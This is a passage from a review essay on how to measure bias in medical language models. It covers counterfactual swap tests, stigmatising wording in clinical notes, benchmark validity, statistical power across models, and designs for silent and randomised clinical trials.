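| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

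Adding "White" changed 16 per cent of answers and adding "Black" changed 19 per cent, so most of the change came from adding a phrase of any kind. The two housing phrases changed almost the same number of answers but in opposite directions, so counting changes alone would not show the largest difference in the table.

Fine-tuning made the Qwen model much more stable without making it ignore new information. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case. But its training data included urgency levels assigned by nurses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have inherited bias from those labels. Adding a phrase about race might not reveal such bias, because the bias could be tied to other details in the notes.

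### Cases chosen to provoke bias

The triage audit used ordinary records, whereas Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst case in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. Doctors selected some of the 415 bias cases from an existing collection, keeping those most likely to expose unfairness, and clinicians wrote the rest for the same purpose. Each of 15 models first answered the original case. An attacking model then read the case and the answer, and picked the edit most likely to change the recommendation without changing the illness.

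Changing the patient's identity, such as their ethnicity, income or gender, altered an average of 24.0 per cent of answers. Rewriting the patient's words in another language, dialect or tone altered 23.9 per cent, and adding emotion altered 24.1 per cent. A single sentence that invited a common reasoning error, such as deferring to authority or following a recent case, altered 81.1 per cent. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues attribute the 81 per cent to "simple cognitive or demographic cues", but the demographic cues altered far fewer answers.

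The 24 per cent figure measures how easily someone can push a model into a different answer. It does not estimate how often a patient's identity changes a model's advice in practice, because doctors selected the cases and the attacker selected the change. The tested models, which include o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest.

### Bias from wording that names no group

Huang and colleagues found that stigmatising language lowered attitude scores in all nine models. They also tested whether the wording of a note matters more than the patient's identity, by running each version of a case with 128 combinations of details such as name, age, gender and race. The stigmatising phrases affected treatment far more than any of these details. A single stigmatising sentence changed the models' decisions significantly, and the effect grew with more sentences.

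A model can therefore pass a swap test and still treat groups unequally if clinicians write about them differently. Huang and colleagues cite a study of racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility in hospital records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the stated race in a note never changes a model's recommendation, and that the model recommends strong pain relief to 60 per cent of patients whose notes express doubt about their pain and 80 per cent of other patients. If 30 per cent of notes about Black patients and 10 per cent of notes about white patients express such doubt, the model will recommend the drug to 74 per cent of Black patients and 78 per cent of white patients.

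Intrinsic tests that pair group words with diseases or traits can't detect this either. In a phrase such as "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", the harmful word is "insisting", which doesn't refer to any racial group. A developer could make a model's associations with "Black" and "white" identical without changing how it responds to that phrase.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of harm. The scoring gives the most points to the most intensive option, such as both a scan and a referral to a surgeon for knee pain, but the most intensive care is not always the best. Some of the paired phrases also differ in content. One neutral version describes a patient who has about eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. The stigmatising version describes him as "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department, but leaves out the reason for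 the visits. Part of the change in treatment could come from this missing information.

For each disease, Huang and colleagues tried using instructions to reduce the effect of the wording on the model it had affected most. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having it rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well.

### From exam questions to clinical text

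Real records contain loaded wording like this, as well as abbreviations, errors and gaps. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from clinical notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on questions from the American licensing exam, scored 44.2 out of 100 overall. The highest score without worked examples was 44.8, from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

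Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model and concludes that it handled fewer than half of the tasks. But the 44.8 is an average of different measures of success across very different tasks, not the share of tasks the model handled. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another, but 9.9 at matching text to standard medical codes. A hospital choosing a model for one of these tasks would learn little from the average.

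The scores also depend on the prompt. Adding five worked examples raised the best overall score to 55.5 and OpenBioLLM 8B's score from 14.2 to 33.1. The same model had a recall of only about 5 per cent in CLIMB's test on hospital notes. Some of the very poor results for medical models in CLIMB may therefore reflect trouble with the task format more than a lack of medical knowledge.

Wu and colleagues report results by language, specialty and stage of care, but not by patients' race or sex. Their one clean comparison between languages uses a task in English and its full Russian translation, and every model did better in English. The comparison resembles a counterfactual swap, although flaws in the translation could explain part of the difference.

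Studies that compare patient groups on real notes often have too few patients. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, the largest Llama model identified symptoms in clinical notes with 95 per cent precision for both men and women. But one of the two test sets included only one Asian patient and two Black patients, so it could not show whether the model was equally accurate across races.

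### When people use the output

A model's answer affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public consulted chat models about medical problems. They worked out where performance fell between the benchmark and actual use:

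| How the model received the case | Condition identified correctly |
|---|---|
| A doctor's complete description, in one prompt | 95% |
| A patient's description, in one prompt | 83% |
| A conversation with several turns | 64% |
| Real users consulting the model in the trial | 34% |

People without a model did just as well as the users in the last row. Raman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks using patients' own words and longer conversations could account for about half of the fall. The other half depends on what people do with the advice, which only a study of their behaviour can measure. They warn that the split comes from one trial and may not apply elsewhere.

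They don't break these losses down by patient group, but each step could create a gap between groups that a swap test on doctors' descriptions would miss. People who have less medical vocabulary, or who write in a second language, may leave out details that the model needs. Some groups may also have more reason to distrust the model's advice.

When a model advises clinicians, its advice could change their own biases. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, with the same symptoms. The doctors made decisions about triage, risk and treatment, then reconsidered them after receiving advice from GPT-4. According to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized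 controlled trial*, a later account of the experiment, the researchers did not tell the doctors that the patient's identity was part of the study, so that they would not guard against bias.

This design can show whether advice makes doctors' decisions for the two patients more similar, which no test of the model alone can. But race and sex changed together, so it can't separate their effects. An experiment with about 25 doctors per version would reliably detect a gap in a single yes-or-no decision only if the gap were around 40 percentage points or larger.

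### Trials that report results by patient group

Very few trials or deployments of medical language models report results by patient group, and fewer still report patients' health by group. One exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. It then counted how many of its 9,691 patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

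Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the model and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the model's effect varied by patients' sex or age.

This is weak evidence that the tool was equally good for everyone, because the trial had only 196 treatment failures to compare. If failures were spread evenly between the sexes, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if the odds ratio for one sex were more than about twice that for the other. Patients' care also depends on whether clinicians follow the model's advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but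 clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the warnings and ignored nearly a quarter. If they ignored sound advice more often for some patients than for others, care could be unfair even if the model were fair.

There is almost no data on whether downstream bias tests predict unequal care, because most studies don't examine bias. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only 18 of its studies (23 per cent) included any analysis of bias, and only five had planned in advance to compare groups. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, which reviewed 121 studies of medical prediction tools more broadly, found that 105 did not mention equity. Measuring a correlation between downstream test results and unequal care would require both kinds of result for many models, and it is hard to find both for even one.

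### Can a benchmark show that a model is ready?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks cannot establish that a clinical model is ready for use. They point out that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. They would use benchmarks to develop methods and find promising models, but justify deployment with other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow patients from the time a tool comes into use. Another version of *Position* makes the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness.

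Raman and colleagues agree that benchmarks are not enough, but they attribute this to unstated assumptions. They want each benchmark to come with a record of who wrote the cases, whether the cases were complete, and whether the model's answer counted as the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold locally and test the doubtful ones, starting with the cheapest to test. If all the assumptions held, the benchmark score should be close to the model's performance in use. Wu and colleagues object to relying on trials because they are slow and expensive and cannot cover every use of a model.

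Both sides would use benchmarks to narrow the choice of models, and neither would deploy a model on a benchmark score alone, so their positions are closer than they appear. But narrowing the choice still requires scores that rank models roughly correctly. Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59 is some evidence that they do so for accuracy, but there is no comparable figure for bias.

Swap tests still have an advantage over intrinsic tests, whether or not they predict patient outcomes, because they can find faults in a model's clinical output. If a model recommends weaker pain relief when only the patient's race is changed, in a case where race should make no difference, a hospital could reasonably reject the model for that alone. A strong association between "Black" and "noncompliant" is a reason to investigate, but it may never affect a clinical decision. Passing either test is much weaker evidence,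 because the model could still respond to a phrase in the notes that casts doubt on the patient, and clinicians could still follow its advice for some patients but not others.

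## What study would settle the question

Existing studies have not settled the question, mainly because they compared too few models, tested different biases in the benchmark and the medical task, or changed a model's associations without measuring all the effects. Each of the three meanings of "predict" needs its own study design: a comparison across models, a comparison of cases within one model, or an experiment that changes a model's associations.

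Psychologists have long had similar problems with tests of depression and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) applied psychologists' methods to bias in language models. A reliable test gives similar results when researchers repeat it, for example with reworded prompts. A valid test measures the bias its designers meant to measure. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same bias (convergent validity) and should not correlate with unrelated qualities, such as a model's general ability (discriminant validity).

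*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two checks as the core of test validation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 papers on benchmarks and includes a checklist for designers. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that downstream measures also need validating, because harm is hard to observe directly too.

### Comparing many models

If the true correlation between intrinsic scores and clinical bias is r, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with about

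$$N = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

independent models. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The last column of the table shows what each correlation would be worth to a hospital choosing between two models, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve:

| True correlation | Models needed | How often the model with the lower intrinsic score is the less biased of the two |
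|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 86% |

Rank correlations need slightly more models. With 13 models, CLIMB could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.7 or higher, and had about a one in six chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would be of little use to a hospital, because the benchmark would pick the less biased of two models only somewhat more often than a coin toss would.

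Models from one family are not independent, because they share training data and methods. The 19 models that Cao and colleagues compared came from only about six families. *PhyloLM* (2024) used models' output to estimate how closely they are related, and these estimates alone predicted about 48 per cent of the variation in their benchmark scores. Those benchmarks measured ability, so the figure for bias may differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem with groups of related benchmark questions. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

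Suppose a study has 85 models in 17 families of five, and family membership accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in both the intrinsic score and clinical bias. The usual correction divides the number of models by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7, or 2.96, so the 85 models provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 250 models grouped in this way.

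Linguists have this problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's features into a part shared by its family and a part of its own, and estimates a correlation for each part. A study of language models could do the same with families of models. A hospital could then use the correlation between families to help choose a developer, and the correlation within families to help choose among one developer's models.

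### Noise in both measurements

Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{intrinsic}} \times R_{\text{downstream}}}$$

If the two tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as about 0.33, and detecting it requires about 70 models instead of 20. A test with k times as many similar items has a reliability of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), where R is its original reliability. Quadrupling the length of both tests would therefore raise their reliabilities to 0.80 and 0.86. The correlation would then appear as about 0.50, and 29 models would be enough.

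Adding models without lengthening the tests makes researchers more confident in an estimate that is still too low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) gives an example from psychological experiments in which a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks appeared as 0.33. Researchers can correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root in the formula, but the result is unstable when reliability is low. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1.

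Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain for human test-takers in *The reliability paradox*. Suppose a swap test measures each model's gap between men and women with a typical error of 5 percentage points. If the models' true gaps vary by 5 points, reliability is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5. If they vary by only 2 points, reliability is 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14. A test can therefore show clear bias in every model and still be nearly useless for ranking them.

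*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that noise can also make a correlation look too strong when the errors in the two measurements are related. If both tests used the same few names, a model's unusual response to one name could affect both scores, so the two tests should use different names and wording.

General ability could also distort the comparison, since a weak model that answers at random may seem unbiased, as van der Wal and colleagues warn. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how accurate a model must be to enter the bias comparison. They should also correlate intrinsic scores with clinical accuracy across all the models, including the weak ones, and report that result separately.

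A correlation of zero across 85 independent models would have a 95 per cent interval of about −0.21 to 0.21. If both tests were reliable, this would support the sceptics' view that benchmark scores are a poor guide for choosing between models. The same result from 13 models would be inconclusive, with an interval of −0.55 to 0.55. Defenders would need an interval entirely above about 0.5, because below that, choosing the model with the better score would give the less biased of two models at most two-thirds of the time. With 85 models, this would require an observed correlation of about 0.65.

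Researchers might find some of the data in published studies. Rao, Boutrous and colleagues (2026) are screening 41,143 records for a systematic review described in *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*. They plan to summarise the findings in words, so someone else would have to calculate any correlations.

### Comparing cases within a model

Within one model, the intrinsic and downstream tests should cover the same groups, condition and decision. For example, the intrinsic test could measure how much more strongly the model links chest pain with anxiety for women than for men. The downstream test would use chest-pain cases that differ only in the patient's sex, and measure how often the model recommends a heart test. Clinicians would first have to agree that the patient's sex should not affect that decision.

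Before testing, the researchers should write down their prediction that the more strongly the model links women's chest pain with anxiety, the less often it recommends heart tests for women compared with men. Otherwise they could explain a result in either direction afterwards, as Jia and colleagues did with their reversed odds ratios. The two tests should also run in separate conversations, so that the word associations the model produces in one cannot affect its recommendations in the other.

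Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) offer a template in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They matched each MedQA exam question with ten real clinical notes that involved the same drug or diagnosis. They then calculated

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the real case} \mid \text{correct on the exam question})$$

and compared it with the model's accuracy on all the real cases. For Llama 3, α was 56 per cent and overall accuracy was 48 per cent. For GPT-4, which often gave no answer on real notes, the figures were 29 and 28. Alaa and colleagues call the improvement small, but across the seven models it ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points. The rank correlation between exam scores and real accuracy, calculated from their figures, is about zero. The exam therefore gave some information about which cases a model would get right, but none about which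 of the seven models to choose.

A bias study could measure how often a model makes biased decisions on topics where it has a strong association, and compare that with the rate on all topics. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 topics, but researchers can write new topics more easily than they can find new models. The topics should come from different areas of medicine, because five heart conditions might give such similar results that they add little more information than one.

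The study should also test mismatched pairs, in which the association has little to do with the medical decision. A model's association between women and anxiety, for example, should predict its decisions about chest pain better than its decisions about broken wrists. If it predicts both equally well, the score may reflect how the model reacts to any mention of sex. Defenders would be right that the choice of topic matters if, in most of the models tested, matched associations predicted biased decisions in the expected direction and did so better than mismatched ones. The sceptics would be right if reliable tests found no such difference.

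### Changing the associations

An experiment on debiasing needs at least three versions of one model. One is the original, and in the second, researchers weaken the association between a group and a condition. The third is a control, in which they edit an unrelated association, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness, until the model's predictions on neutral text have changed by the same amount. Without the control, they could not tell whether a change in clinical output came from the weaker association or from editing the model at all. A fourth version with a stronger association would show whether clinical bias also rises when the benchmark score rises.

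Researchers should first confirm that the score fell, using a second intrinsic test that was not used in the editing. They should then measure group gaps, swap effects and accuracy on the same clinical task. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues did both.

The records should come from a hospital whose data nobody used to train or edit the model. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run benchmark validations themselves and report only the results, so that patient records stay in the hospital. A hospital could run this experiment the same way, but it would need many records. Estimating a recall gap to within 5 percentage points, when recall is around 75 per cent, takes about 580 patients with the disease in each group, or about 11,500 patients per group if 5 per cent have the disease. Comparing two versions of a model on the same patients usually takes fewer.

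| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The gap narrows with the targeted edit but not the control, and accuracy holds | Lowering the score made the model fairer, as defenders predict |
| The score falls on both intrinsic tests, but the gap stays the same | Lowering the score did not help, as sceptics predict |
| Both edits narrow the gap equally | The association was probably not responsible |
| The gap narrows only because recall falls in the group with better results | The model became more equal without helping anyone |

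The second result would support the sceptics only if it were precise enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement. A result from one model would not establish the same for all models, so researchers should repeat the experiment in several model families.

### What the score adds to a counterfactual swap

An intrinsic score could predict clinical bias without giving a developer any new information. A developer can measure clinical output directly by running two versions of fifty written cases ten times each, which requires only 1,000 answers. The study should test whether the intrinsic score adds to what those answers show.

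Suppose that, across many models, intrinsic scores correlate at 0.4 with bias on real hospital records, swap results correlate with it at 0.6, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.5. The share of the variation in bias that the two tests explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{0.4^2 + 0.6^2 - 2(0.4)(0.6)(0.5)}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.37$$

The swap test alone explains 0.36 of the variance, so the intrinsic score adds almost nothing. If the two tests were unrelated, they would together explain 0.52, and the intrinsic score would be well worth including. Researchers should test the prediction on model families they did not use to fit it, since adding any measure improves the fit to data already seen.

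Intrinsic tests might be more useful where swap tests are difficult. A half-trained model may be unable to follow triage instructions, but researchers can still measure its associations. They could score copies of models saved during training and see whether the scores predict bias in the finished models. They could also give two teams the same budget for finding biased topics, with one team choosing topics by intrinsic score and the other running a few swaps on every topic. If the first team found more of the biased topics, the intrinsic test would be worth using even if it ranked models badly.

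### Rating written answers

Swap tests are easiest to score when the model chooses from a list, but much medical advice is free text. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) provides three rating forms and seven sets of questions, 4,668 in all, most of them designed to draw out biased answers. Raters use the first form to judge a single answer, the second to compare two answers to one question, and the third to judge answers to two questions that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances.

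On the third form, raters judge whether the ideal answers should differ, so not every difference is treated as bias. Physicians thought the ideal answers should differ for 57 per cent of pairs, while health equity experts thought so for 68 per cent.

The study collected more than 17,000 ratings from 806 people, mainly of answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. On a mixed set of ordinary and provocative questions, a majority of physicians found bias in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, compared with 8 per cent for equity experts and 21 per cent for members of the public. Agreement among physicians was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score was low partly because they reported bias so rarely, and a measure that allows for this gave 0.74.

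The raters also missed known errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth that skin thickness differs between Black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Averaging hundreds of ratings would make a model's overall score more reliable, but it would not reveal a bias that most raters overlook. An intrinsic test that detected such a bias would appear to be wrong.

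Pfohl and colleagues say their tools cannot show how a model would affect health in a particular setting. They call for evaluations tied to a specific use and population, which means testing the model where people would use it.

### Silent running on live records

In a silent trial, a model processes live patient records, but clinicians cannot see its answers. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's performance fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, performance rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside medical records, can also reveal whether developers selected past patients using information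 that would not have existed at the time of prediction.

A silent trial could also include a swap test. The model would read each live note twice, once as written and once with the patient's group changed, so researchers could measure swap effects and performance gaps on the same patients. The notes would contain the hospital's own wording, including any phrases that cast doubt on certain patients.

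The study would mainly require time and staff to connect the model to the hospital's records. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run that covered 1,052 admissions. If a tenth of those admissions had been from a minority group, and a tenth of that group had the condition of interest, only about ten cases would have been available to measure the model's recall for the group. A useful bias study would therefore need several hospitals or several years.

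Silent trials still need approval and protection for patients' data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says American ethics boards can usually review these trials quickly, but must decide whether the model counts as a medical device and require bias checks across patient groups. In Britain, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used anonymised data, and hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

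Researchers also have to decide beforehand what to do if the model detects an urgent illness that clinicians have missed. Warning the clinicians would change the care under study, but not warning them could harm the patient.

### Randomised use by clinicians

The safest way to test how a model's advice affects clinicians, which a silent trial cannot show, is to use written or filmed cases, as in Goh and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to receive advice from the original or the debiased model, and vary the patient's race and sex separately. This puts no patient at risk and mainly requires clinicians' time.

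A live trial would randomly assign clinicians or clinics to work with or without the model, then compare treatment and health between patient groups. Such trials have to be very large. Suppose 70 per cent of patients normally receive a treatment. Detecting an overall change of 5 percentage points requires about 2,600 patients. Detecting that the change is 5 points larger in one group than in the other requires about 10,500 patients if the groups are equal in size, and about 29,000 if one group makes up only a tenth of patients. These numbers rise further because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. Even Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya would have been too small for either comparison between groups.

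*AI as an intervention* describes randomised trials as expensive and recommends first running silent trials and carefully analysing past data. *DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper alternative for models that show an alert only when a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold. Researchers can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the alert. This measures the alert's effect only on patients near the threshold, and comparing that effect between groups would again require many such patients.

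Ethics also limits which versions of a model a live trial can include. Researchers cannot strengthen a harmful association and then let clinicians use the model on patients. It would also be hard to justify assigning patients to the original model if a swap test had already shown that it recommends weaker pain relief for Black patients. A live trial could compare the debiased model with usual care, but that would not show whether lowering the intrinsic score caused any difference. That evidence would have to come mainly from written cases and silent running.
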